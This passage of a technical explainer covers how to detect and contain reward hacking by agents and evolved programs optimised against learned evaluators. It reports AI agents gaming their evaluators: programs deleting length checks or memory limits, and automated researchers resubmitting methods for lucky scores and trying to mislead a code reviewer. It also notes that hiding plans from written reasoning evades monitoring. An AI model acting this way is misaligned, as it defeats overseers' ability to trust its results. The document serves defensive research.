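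The gap between the judge and the panel therefore already existed at the first comparison. Some of it probably predates training, because a judge that makes mistakes will wrongly credit a few new criteria whenever the answers vary. The increase in the gap is better evidence of exploitation than its initial size.

The average scores changed less. The table shows the panel's score for the medical run with the weak judge, and results on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

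| Training step | Panel score, weak judge | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The weak judge's score rose almost to the end. The panel score levelled off at about step 250, and the HealthBench result peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. A developer who plotted only averages would have seen a plateau and then a slight decline. The share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected gave a much clearer signal because it isolates what the agents have just learned.

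The panel is an imperfect measure of quality, and on one test it was hardly better than the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B. On answers from older models, the panel's unanimous rejections matched medical experts' verdicts with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances the two kinds of error) of 80.5, compared with 80.2 for GPT-OSS-120B and 76.3 for GPT-4o-mini.

The panel and the training judge also used the same rubrics, so neither could detect faults that the rubrics left out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with the strong judge against the starting model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and far longer. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including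 something, and very little penalised errors or padding. An independent measure should therefore include some judgements made without the training rubric.

### When does the gap open?

If nobody knows an evaluator's mistakes, it is hard to tell when agents start exploiting them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by deliberately adding mistakes to the evaluator. They trained a small language model using a judge's score from 0 to 1 as the reward, plus a bonus of 0.5 for any answer with a chosen feature. They used the score without the bonus to measure quality.

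They dated the exploit to the first step at which the average bonus reached a threshold and the feature was common among the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, with the threshold for the average bonus between 0.08 and 0.12, and used the step that came up most often. An average of 0.10 means a fifth of the answers earned the bonus.

| Task | Planted feature | Step at which exploitation began | Range across thresholds |
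|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Warm closing phrases | 68 | 68–79 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 |
| Following instructions | Three-part layout | 301 | 301–443 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |

In two further runs, with warm closings for instructions and the three-part layout for health questions, the model never exploited the bonus. The bonus was the same size in every run, so its size doesn't explain the differences in timing. Early in training, warm closings and particular words were about as common in good answers as in poor ones, but the odds of finding self-praise in a good answer were about half those in a poor one. Training for quality therefore discouraged self-praise at first, which may have delayed the model's discovery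 that it earned a bonus. A developer who stopped checking after 400 steps with no sign of exploitation would have missed it in both self-praise runs.

A planted bonus could make the model much worse. On HealthBench, the small model scored 42.8 out of 100 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

These gaps were easier to measure than real ones because Wang and colleagues knew the bonus exactly. Their unbiased judge differed from human scores by 0.095 on average, about the size of the gap they used to determine when the exploit appeared. A developer comparing two real judges has to distinguish a gap of that size from the judges' own errors. Averaging over many answers reduces random errors but not shared or systematic ones.

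Comparing answers from different stages of training can reveal exploits. Wang and colleagues had a language-model agent search the training logs, without access to the quality score, for features that became more common. The agent found an exploit in all six runs and, in five of them, identified when it began to within 16 steps. A simpler monitor that examined samples from each step separately missed the exploit in three runs, because a feature such as a friendly closing looks harmless until it appears in nearly every answer.

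### How many human labels?

Human labels are the best protection against mistakes that all the models share, but small samples are noisy. Suppose 80% of answers are supported at one checkpoint, and the developer wants to notice if the share falls to 70%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For separate random samples at the two checkpoints, the number of labels needed at each is

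$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares, 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate, and 0.84 comes from the chance of detection. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% requires 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 labels at each checkpoint.

| Supported answers fall from 80% to | Labels needed at each checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 80 |
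| 70% | about 290 |
| 75% | about 1,090 |

Halving the fall roughly quadruples the work. With 50 labels, a developer would usually miss a fall of ten points.

Using the same questions at both checkpoints can reduce the number needed. Suppose 15% of questions go from a supported answer to an unsupported one, and 5% go the other way. The net fall is still ten points, but questions whose answers stay supported or stay unsupported no longer add noise, so about 150 questions are enough. Annotators should see the old and new answers in mixed order, without knowing which is which, so that a gradual change in their standards doesn't look like a change in the agents.

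Repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm. Ten independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Using a level of 0.5% for each keeps the overall chance near 5% but raises the requirement from 290 labels to about 490. To reduce labelling, the controls can be run at every checkpoint, with human labels collected only at a few fixed points and whenever a control falls below its baseline. The fixed points are necessary because the controls may miss a shared mistake.

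A language-model judge can supplement the human labels, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that a judge no more capable than the model it judges can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

### When to stop

Renz and colleagues proposed stopping when the control scores stop rising. Stopping when the evaluator score levels off works only if that happens soon after quality peaks. *Critical-State RL* (2026) illustrates the favourable case with a formula in which the evaluator score is $1-e^{-\theta}$ and true quality is $1-e^{-\theta}-0.15\,\theta$, where $\theta$ is the amount of training. Quality peaks when $e^{-\theta}=0.15$, at $\theta\approx1.9$. Stopping on noisy measurements of quality ended the run at step 9 on average, with a quality of 0.560. Stopping on the evaluator score ended it at step 19, with quality only 0.013 lower, at 0.547. In the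 run with the weak medical judge, however, the evaluator score kept rising almost to the last step, so waiting for it to level off would not have stopped the run in time.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules on simulated training runs. In 60% of the reinforcement learning runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the healthy runs, quality rose until the end, with some noise.

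| Stopping rule | Declining runs stopped | Healthy runs wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| At a fixed point in the run | 100% | 64.5% |
| When the training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| After two consecutive falls in measured quality | 99.3% | 1.5% |

The training loss, which the learning algorithm minimises, levelled off at a similar point in both kinds of run, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart. Waiting for two falls in quality avoided most false alarms, while a rule requiring four was hardly ever triggered. Checking quality after every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computing, but checking after every 30% saved less than 1%, because the second fall came too late.

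The false-alarm rate is low only if healthy runs keep improving. If quality is constant and only the measurements vary, three consecutive measurements have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order, and ten measurements have a 77% chance of including two consecutive falls. Stopping a flat run loses little, but the same noise can hide slow improvement, so the developer should also require the total fall to be larger than chance would explain.

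A single real fall in true quality can be informative when the developer increases only the strength of optimisation, such as $n$ in best-of-n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true quality then changes direction at most once. That allows four shapes, which Wahi credits to an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025): steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. If quality has clearly risen and then fallen, more optimisation of the same kind won't make it rise again. A fall at the very start is less conclusive, because a rise could still follow. The proof doesn't cover a run in which the developer also changes the training data or settings.

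Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no panel. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the prompt, generated answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were when the same model saw only the question. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. But this signal depends entirely on the rubric, so it can't detect the loss of accuracy and brevity that the rubric didn't penalise.

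Whatever the stopping rule, the developer has to save the agents at every checkpoint, because a rule based on falling quality always triggers after the peak. The natural checkpoint to return to is the one with the highest measured quality. That measurement is partly luck, like any top score, so the developer should label a fresh sample of answers from that checkpoint before using its agents.

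## Extra checks for a population: inheritance, sharing and picking winners

The checks so far work for any number of agents, but a population adds risks. Many agents search at once, which makes it more likely that one will find an exploit. Offspring can then inherit it, and other agents can copy it from a shared record such as a leaderboard. At the end, the developer picks the top scorer, which may have scored highest because of an exploit.

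Suppose each of 50 separate searches has a 2% chance of finding an exploit. The chance that at least one finds it is 64%. If the searches exchange nothing, the developer can expect the exploit to ruin about one of them, but if they share code, it can spread and ruin them all.

### How fast an exploit takes over

Suppose a population has 1,000 agents, and each generation keeps the top 5% as parents. Each of these 50 parents has 20 offspring, which replace the old population. One agent has an exploit that ranks it above every agent without the exploit, and its offspring all inherit it. That agent becomes a parent, so the next generation has 20 carriers, or 2% of the population. All 20 become parents, so the generation after that has 400 carriers, or 40%. Those carriers fill all 50 parent places, so every agent in the following generation has the exploit.

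| Generation | Carriers among 1,000 agents | Carriers among the 50 parents | Chance that 50 randomly chosen agents include a carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (0.1%) | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 20 (2%) | 20 | 65% |
| 2 | 400 (40%) | 50 | almost 100% |
| 3 | 1,000 (100%) | 50 | 100% |

A developer who inspects the population every five generations may therefore see no sign of the exploit at one inspection and find every agent using it at the next.

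Inheritance doesn't have to be perfect. If a share $k$ of the population become parents and a share $h$ of a carrier's offspring keep the exploit, the carriers' share changes from $p$ to

$$p'=h\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{p}{k}\right)$$

While the exploit is rare, it spreads whenever $h$ is greater than $k$. With $k=5\%$, an exploit that only one offspring in ten retains still doubles its share every generation at first, although it can never exceed 10% of the population. Gentler selection slows the spread of both exploits and real improvements. If the top half become parents and inheritance is perfect, the exploit takes over in ten generations instead of three.

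### Re-measuring part of the population

Engineers met this problem long before anyone evolved language-model agents, when they used approximate models, called surrogates, to avoid running airflow simulations that could take more than ten hours each. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, Jin warns that a search guided only by a surrogate is very likely to end at a false optimum, a design that is best according to the surrogate but not according to the original measure.

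The remedy is evolution control, which means using the original measure for part of the search. Jin distinguishes two forms. In individual-based control, the engineer re-measures some designs in each generation. In generation-based control, the engineer re-measures every design in some generations and relies on the approximate model in the others. For learned evaluators, the original measure would be careful human labels or the true outcome of a task.

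Suppose the developer of the 1,000 agents can collect 1,000 labels over 20 generations. That is enough to label 50 agents in every generation or every agent in one generation. With 50 labels per generation, the developer can check every prospective parent, and so sees the first carrier before it has any offspring. A single complete check could come many generations after the takeover, but it would also reveal good agents that the evaluator scores too low, which never appear among the parents.

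Which agents are re-measured matters as much as how many. Jin describes a "best" strategy, which takes the candidates with the highest approximate scores, and a random strategy. The best strategy is better at catching exploits because, in the table above, checking the 50 parents is certain to include the first carrier, while a random sample of the same size has a 5% chance. But top scorers are overrated even when no agent is exploiting the evaluator, so they give a distorted picture of the population. A sensible compromise is to use most of the labels on prospective parents and a few on random agents. Jin's survey also includes a method that sorts candidates into clusters and measures one representative of each, which a developer could use to make sure that a new kind of behaviour gets at least one label.

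The approximate model may be accurate in one part of the search and poor in another, so Jin recommends re-measuring more often when the model is less accurate, rather than on a fixed schedule. The developer can estimate the model's accuracy from the labels already collected. If half the prospective parents turn out to be bad, the next generation needs more labels than usual.

An approximate model also does less harm if it only proposes candidates. In *Guided Evolution with Binary Discriminators for ML Program Search*, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2024) trained a discriminator during the search to predict which of two programs was better, and used it to choose promising programs without fully evaluating each one. If every chosen program still gets a full evaluation before it becomes a parent, a mistake by the discriminator can waste an evaluation or lose a good program, but it can't give a bad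 program a high score. But Jin also describes methods that save evaluations by estimating an offspring's score from its parents' scores. The offspring of a candidate that used an exploit would then inherit its undeserved score, even if they had lost the exploit.

Labels used to choose which agents become parents are part of the optimisation, so they are no longer an independent measure. If the annotators all miss the same fault, the population will shift towards agents that have it. The developer therefore needs other labels that never affect selection.

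### Exploits in evolved programs

Several cases from 2025 and 2026 come from program search, in which a language model edits a population of programs and the best ones become parents. Ordinary code did most of the scoring, rather than a learned evaluator, so the faults were missing checks, not look-alike features. But selection and inheritance work the same way with either kind of evaluator, and it is easier to see exactly what went wrong in code.

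*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evolved programs to shrink the memory in which a language model stores intermediate results for a long text. Each program rated the pieces of the text and was supposed to return a list of only the most important ones. The scoring code then tested how well the language model answered questions with the reduced memory, but it didn't check the length of the list. In two of four runs, the best program had lost the code that shortened the list, so it returned every piece and didn't shrink the memory. Both programs scored 95.6 out of 100, the same as the language model scored with its full memory.

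After the repair, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0 on a full test that discarded 88% of the memory, compared with 69.2 for an existing method. Apart from the exploit, one program therefore had a reasonable rating rule and the other a useless one, yet both had received the same score before the repair. Once an exploit earns the maximum score, selection no longer favours the better programs among those that contain it.

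A longer run discarded a genuine find. At iteration 1,073, the best program scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 of the best policy the team had found by other means. At iteration 1,264, a program from another line replaced it with a score of 95.6. The new program had dropped the same piece of code, this time from a section that a comment marked as off limits, but the search software did not enforce the comment. Poudel and colleagues went back and reported the earlier program instead of the final one. Their remedy is to treat a list of the wrong length as invalid output and give it no score.

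*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used similar tools on ten problems in computer systems. One program had to spread work evenly over the processors that run a language model made of many specialised parts, called experts. It balanced the work very well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The team then required at least one working copy of every expert. Another program, meant to send data to several places at low cost, cut the cost by 90% by leaving out some of the data. A third program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on.

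Cheng and colleagues found that such exploits were more common and subtler when the language model could rewrite a whole file than when it could edit only a marked section. They recommend starting with restricted edits, and compare limiting the number of changed lines to the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. The comparison is loose, since the missing code in the memory programs was only a few characters long.

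A developer can catch the crudest exploits by working out in advance how high an honest score could be. A compressed memory that does exactly as well as the full one deserves a second look. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) used a task where the limit follows from geometry. Programs had to fit 26 circles into a square of side 1 without overlaps and make the sum of the radii as large as possible. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, so

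$$\pi\sum_i r_i^2\le 1,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \sum_i r_i\le\sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}}\approx 2.88$$

The best human result was 2.634. Without any protection, some programs written by the stronger of two language models scored above 10 billion. A simple upper limit on the score removes those programs, but not one that gains a few hundredths by letting circles overlap slightly.

Ishibashi and colleagues therefore added a second agent that reads the code of each new program and keeps suspected exploits out of the parent pool. It flagged none of the weaker model's programs. For the stronger model, it flagged 17% of programs when agents could look up all earlier attempts in a shared database and 8% when they couldn't. Copying might explain the difference, but each rate is an average over only two runs.

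They also conclude that removing exploits improved the search with the stronger model, but their table of results does not support this. The best valid score was 2.636 in both settings without the second agent, and 2.636 and 2.631 in the two settings with it. The evidence supports using the second agent to keep the records clean, but not to get better programs.

Such a reviewer also has to be very reliable if it checks programs one at a time. Suppose it catches each carrier in the population of 1,000 independently with probability $d$. The exploit's share then grows by a factor of $20\,(1-d)$ per generation while it is rare. With $d=80\%$, the share still quadruples each generation, and the exploit takes over in five generations instead of three. To stop the spread, the reviewer must catch more than 95% of carriers. A less reliable reviewer may be enough if the developer checks all the relatives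 after one discovery. A reviewer that catches 30% of carriers has a 99.9% chance of catching at least one of 20. This calculation also assumes independent judgements, but a reviewer that misses an exploit once may well miss every copy of it.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Agents don't have to breed for an exploit to spread. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describe agents that share their results instead. In this Anthropic study from August 2026, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one fault of a small language model, such as deception, agreement with a user's false beliefs, or compliance with disguised harmful requests. The study covered ten such faults, with up to 48 hours for each. Every agent repeated the same cycle:

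1. Read a survey of earlier research, a shared forum and the leaderboard, and choose a training method.
2. Write a description of the method before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, another copy of Claude. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model's outputs.
4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. Send the trained model to a separate program for scoring. The score and the code then went to the forum, where the other four agents could build on them.

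The score combined three to five public benchmarks. Some used fixed rules and others used a language model as judge, so part of the scoring was learned. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$c=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{untrained score}}{1-\text{untrained score}}$$

They then took the geometric mean of these values. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 1% of three gaps would score 54% with an ordinary average but only 19% with the geometric mean. The geometric mean therefore makes it hard to win by exploiting one benchmark. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

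The study used separate measurements for optimisation, selection and final evaluation, which a single leaderboard would have combined. The agents worked to raise the public benchmark score. The researchers then picked one method from the leaders using another benchmark, which was hidden from the agents in files their user account could not read. Finally, they tested the chosen method with Petri, an automated audit in which one language model invents scenarios and talks to the trained model, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. They did not use the audit to select anything, so the choice of winner did not inflate its result.

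For all ten faults, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods also beat it in almost every audit comparison, so a large part of the improvement was real. However, the top-ranked methods were little better than those ranked lower. For two faults, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking, with 100 conversations each. Lower ratings mean safer behaviour.

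| Position on the leaderboard | Audit rating, deception | Audit rating, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winner on deception was no better than a middling method, within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have had nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that such small models may have had no room to improve, or that progress near the top was too slow to detect. Luck probably also explains part of the winner's lead. Whatever the reason, a developer should be willing to pass over the top scorer for a slightly lower-scoring one that looks cleaner.

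Using several benchmarks mattered. In a follow-up experiment on disguised harmful requests, three teams each worked on a single benchmark. All three raised their score on it, but the average change on other benchmarks was close to zero. Many high scorers had just learned to refuse more. On one benchmark, methods that failed a check for refusing harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed.

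The same thing happened when the audit became the target. Twelve agents spent a week improving a model with 32 billion parameters, with Petri's ratings as their score. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check reached 21.6, and it met the limit on refusals with no margin. An audit is independent only while nobody optimises against it, and optimising subject to a pass mark produces candidates that barely pass.

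After each run, a language model searched the agents' logs, including their written reasoning, for cheating, and another reviewed the suspicious logs in full. This process confirmed 39 cases in 1,601 trajectories, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to benefit from noise in the scoring, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer who approved the code. Some cases fell into two categories. Only one case, a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked well, reached the top three of a leaderboard, and none became the chosen method.

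This is reassuring about the published results, but 2.4% is only the rate of detected cheating. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that kept its plan out of its written reasoning would have been harder to catch.

### Re-scoring the winners

Resubmitting a method can raise its rank because a leaderboard keeps the highest score. Suppose a method's true score is 60 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of ten submissions averages 64.6, so it will usually outrank a single submission of a method whose true score is 63. If the leaderboard showed the average of all submissions of the same method, resubmitting would only make the score more accurate. Cheng and colleagues similarly recommend running each candidate several times and using the median when scoring is noisy.

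Honest searches have the same problem in a milder form, because the final choice favours luck as well as ability. In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) evolved coding agents by having a language model rewrite the prompts, tools and workflow around a fixed model. Some runs drew on the records of the selected parents, and others on the records of the whole population. The winner of each run was the agent that solved the most of the 60 tasks. Yan and colleagues then ran five of the winners on the same tasks five more times, which made it possible to see how much luck was involved.

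| Tasks | Records used | Score that won | Average of five new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing large projects | Whole population | 75.0% | 70.3% |
| Repairing large projects | Selected parents | 71.7% | 66.3% |
| Programming exercises | Whole population | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| Programming exercises | Selected parents | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Programming exercises | Selected parents, with an added summary | 91.7% | 92.0% |

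Three winners fell by four to five points and two rose slightly. The whole-population winners stayed ahead on both kinds of task, but on the programming exercises their lead over the selected-parents winner without the summary shrank from 10 points to 4. Comparing the winning 75.0% with an outside agent's ordinary average would have been misleading. Fixed tests decided whether each task was solved, so this shows ordinary variation between runs, not a learned evaluator's mistakes.

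Rerunning the finalists on the same tasks corrects only for variation between runs. An agent may also score well because it suits those particular tasks, and only new tasks will show this. If it exploits a mistake in the evaluator, it will score well on new tasks too, and only an independent measure will reveal the problem. The developer should therefore give the finalists new tasks and have people label the results.

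Re-scoring more than one finalist improves the final choice enough to justify the extra labels. In the earlier example with normal errors and 1,000 candidates, the top scorer has an average quality of 2.29. If the developer measures the true quality of the ten highest scorers and picks the best, the average rises to about 3.0. Measuring all 1,000 would raise it to 3.24, so ten measurements recover about three quarters of the quality lost to the evaluator's errors. The developer should again use a fresh sample for the final reported figure.

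This calculation assumes that the ten finalists' errors are unrelated. After a takeover, all ten may carry the same exploit, in which case re-scoring them will show only that none of them is good.

### Auditing by line of descent

In an evolved population, many agents inherit most of their behaviour from a few ancestors. One of the programming runs by Yan and colleagues lasted 20 generations, with two new agents in each. One agent from the second generation was a parent of 30 of the 36 agents that came later, although its score of 43 out of 60 tasks wasn't particularly high. If that agent had carried an exploit, most of the population could have inherited it, and a random sample of the final agents would have consisted largely of the agent's descendants.

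The developer can prepare for this by saving each agent's code, its parents, its score and the shared records it read. During the run, the developer can then label a few agents from every line of descent, so that a large family doesn't use up the whole sample. It is also worth labelling any agent that scores far above its parents, along with those parents. In the memory experiment, such a comparison at iteration 1,264 would have pointed directly to the missing code. A jump alone is not evidence of cheating. In the runs by Yan and colleagues, the largest gains were 17 to 19 tasks over the parent, and the agents had to pass the tasks' own tests.

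When a label reveals an exploit, the developer traces it back to the first ancestor that had it. If agents keep the exploit once they have it, a binary search through 20 ancestors finds where it began in at most five tests. The developer then checks all of that ancestor's descendants, even those with modest scores, because an exploit can stay inactive until another change makes it raise the score.

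Agents can also pick up an exploit by copying, which a record of parents and offspring won't show. In the Anthropic study, an agent could take an idea or a piece of code from a forum post. The search therefore has to include every agent that read the post, and the developer also has to remove the post, because the next agent that reads it can bring the exploit back.

### Keeping several lines alive

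Removing an infected line helps only if other lines still exist. The simplest protection is an archive that permanently keeps the best agents of each line, even if others later score higher. With such an archive, the search at iteration 1,264 could have returned directly to the genuine find. A sudden fall in the number of distinct ancestors behind the current parents is also a useful warning sign. Because this number also falls after a real breakthrough, a sudden fall is a reason to label some agents rather than stop the run.

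Many program searches use islands, which are subpopulations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best members. Ishibashi and colleagues used five islands and copied the top 10% of each to its neighbours after every 50 programs. Separating the islands slows the spread of an exploit but doesn't contain it, because the exchange copies top-scoring programs, including exploits. The exchange is therefore a good place to check. If each island sends one program, labelling five programs for every 50 new ones covers everything that crosses between islands. When there are too many to label, a control evaluator can screen them.

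Jin describes islands that use measures of different accuracy, with designs moving only from more accurate islands to less accurate ones. An exploit that fools a less accurate evaluator therefore can't spread to the more accurate islands. But the more accurate islands can evaluate far fewer candidates, because each evaluation takes more resources, and useful designs found on the less accurate islands never reach them.

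Isolating agents generally worsens results. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum and leaderboard in the experiment on agreement with false beliefs, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap, down from 23.3%. Each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs varied by more than the difference between them, so the size of the loss is uncertain. A developer who wants most of the benefit can let agents share freely within small groups and label each result before it goes to the whole population.

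## What to do when a check fails

A failed check can mean that the evaluator is wrong, that the agents have already learned to exploit it, or both. Retraining the evaluator does not remove an exploit the agents have already learned. If the developer only discards the agents, new ones can learn to exploit the same mistake in the evaluator. The developer therefore often needs to do both.

| Option | What it can fix | Main cost | What may remain |
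|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the evaluator on newly labelled exploits | Mistakes that annotators recognise | New labels, and usually a new run | Exploits that no agent has produced yet |
| Use several evaluators | Mistakes that only some of them make | More computing for every score | Mistakes that they all make |
| Limit the optimisation | Nothing in the evaluator, but rare exploits stay rare | Less improvement | Exploits that are already common |
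| Discard the agents | Exploits that the agents have learned or inherited | The computing spent on them | The evaluator's mistake |
| Stop using the evaluator | The risk of optimising against it | Any further improvement | The need for another way to judge the work |

If a check fails before optimisation, there are no agents to discard, and more labels may be enough to fix the evaluator. Sometimes the developer can change the evaluator's input instead, as with the re-rendered frames in the drawer task.

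### Retraining on newly labelled exploits

The Atari example in the first section comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained agents to play nine games without access to the game score, using a reward model that learned from comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. In most runs, a program replaced the human annotator and chose the clip that earned more points in the game. The largest label schedule had 500 labels at the start and 6,300 more during training, so the reward model kept learning from the agent's current behaviour.

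For each game, they then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The frozen model had already learned from all the labels, so the task should have been easier, but the new agent did not do significantly better in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse because it found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real score collapsed. When labelling continued, the real score sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose. But once an exploit became common in the agent's play, it appeared in the clips sent for labelling, and the reward model learned to score it lower.

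The simulated annotator always had access to the real score. Human annotators did about as well in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Ibarz and colleagues found that people favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. As a result, the reward model gave high reward to behaviour that trapped the agent in pointless repetition. Continued labelling therefore removes exploits only if the annotators judge the intended quality itself.

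New labels also need enough weight in training. If 1,000 labelled exploits are added to 100,000 older examples, they make up only about 1% of the training data. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) handled this by training the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, but a reward model trained this way may forget what it learned from older ones.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared ways of using old labels over four rounds of retraining. In each round, a small language model answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a gold model labelled the better answer in each pair. They trained a new evaluator on the labels, then trained the language model against it for 6,000 steps. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Beyond a KL divergence of about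 200 nats, the gold model's score fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth.

Training each evaluator on the labels from every round worked best. Part of the advantage came from having more data, because by the fourth round this evaluator had 4,000 labelled pairs. But an evaluator trained on only the latest 1,000 pairs also led to much better agents than the first-round evaluator, which was also trained on 1,000. Labels on optimised answers were therefore more useful than the same number of labels on the starting agent's answers.

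Restarting from the original agent in every round gave the most reliable results. When each round continued from the previous round's agent, the agents overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting from a mixture of the previous round's initial and final parameters. This helped on average, but the most overoptimised runs did not recover. The models were small, and the gold model's labels reflected every exploit that lowered the gold score. Human labellers could miss some exploits, so they might need more rounds. Still, the results favour discarding agents that have learned an exploit over retraining them.

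### Choosing which answers to label

Dandapanthula and colleagues describe repeated retraining as the usual defence against reward hacking, but say it is expensive because every round needs new labels and another training run. Their alternative, envelope sampling, is meant to find the important mistakes in one round of labelling before the main run.

The method considers every corrected evaluator $f$ whose scores are close to the current one's. Optimising the starting agent against $f$ would give an agent $\pi_f$. An answer $x$ is worth labelling if at least one of these agents would give it often, so the sampling probability is

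$$\rho^*(x)\ \propto\ \max_f\ \pi_f(x)$$

In practice, the developer doesn't have to train all these agents:

1. Optimise an agent against the current evaluator.
2. Draw answers from this agent, keeping its less probable answers more often than its common ones.
3. Have experts label the answers, and revise the evaluator.
4. Return to the starting agent and optimise it against the revised evaluator.

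The second step favours less probable answers because fixing the highest-scoring exploit can make another one the best choice. Labelling only the optimised agent's most common answers could miss the next exploit.

In one experiment, a language model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and a judge scored their completeness. The judge overrated notes that included invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had mentioned. Dandapanthula and colleagues labelled just eight notes, and another language model used them to rewrite the judge's instructions. The table compares eight notes from the starting agent with eight chosen by envelope sampling, after 128 training updates against the revised judge.

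| Agent | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The envelope notes prevented the damage but barely raised quality above its starting level. GPT-5.6 Terra measured quality in place of physicians, who might have rated it differently.

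A second experiment used questions on which the user believed a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement. The starting model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimisation against the original judge raised this to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on ordinary answers, but it was 2.1% with 256 envelope labels. The model could choose only between the right answer and the user's answer, so the effect of optimisation could be calculated exactly.

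The theoretical guarantee assumes that the true quality is close to the current evaluator's scores, which a developer usually can't check. Envelope sampling can also miss exploits that the agent in the first step almost never produces. It makes good use of a small labelling budget, but it doesn't replace checks during the run.

### Training agents and evaluators against each other

With repeated retraining, people have to keep labelling exploits as fast as agents find them. A more ambitious proposal, the oversight league, would automate most of this work. The agent and the evaluator train against each other, the agent to fool the evaluator and the evaluator to catch it. Each also trains against saved earlier versions of the other, so that the evaluator doesn't forget old exploits. Only the evaluator gets extra training, such as learning to reject inputs that a search has altered to maximise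 their score. The aim is to keep the evaluator slightly ahead, on the assumption that an agent that gained the lead could keep it.

Critics object that nothing makes the contest end at the intended quality, because many evaluators fit the fixed set of good examples that people supply at the start. In the document example, suppose all the initial good answers contain quotations. An evaluator that requires both support and quotations fits them as well as one that requires only support, and the contest could produce a very robust version of either.

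Supporters of oversight leagues answer this objection by saying that the agent keeps supplying new bad examples, each of which rules out some of the wrong evaluators. They point to generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce realistic images while another learns to tell them from real ones. This contest can make the images much more realistic, although visible flaws remain. The supporters are unsure whether similar pressure would be enough to produce an accurate evaluator.

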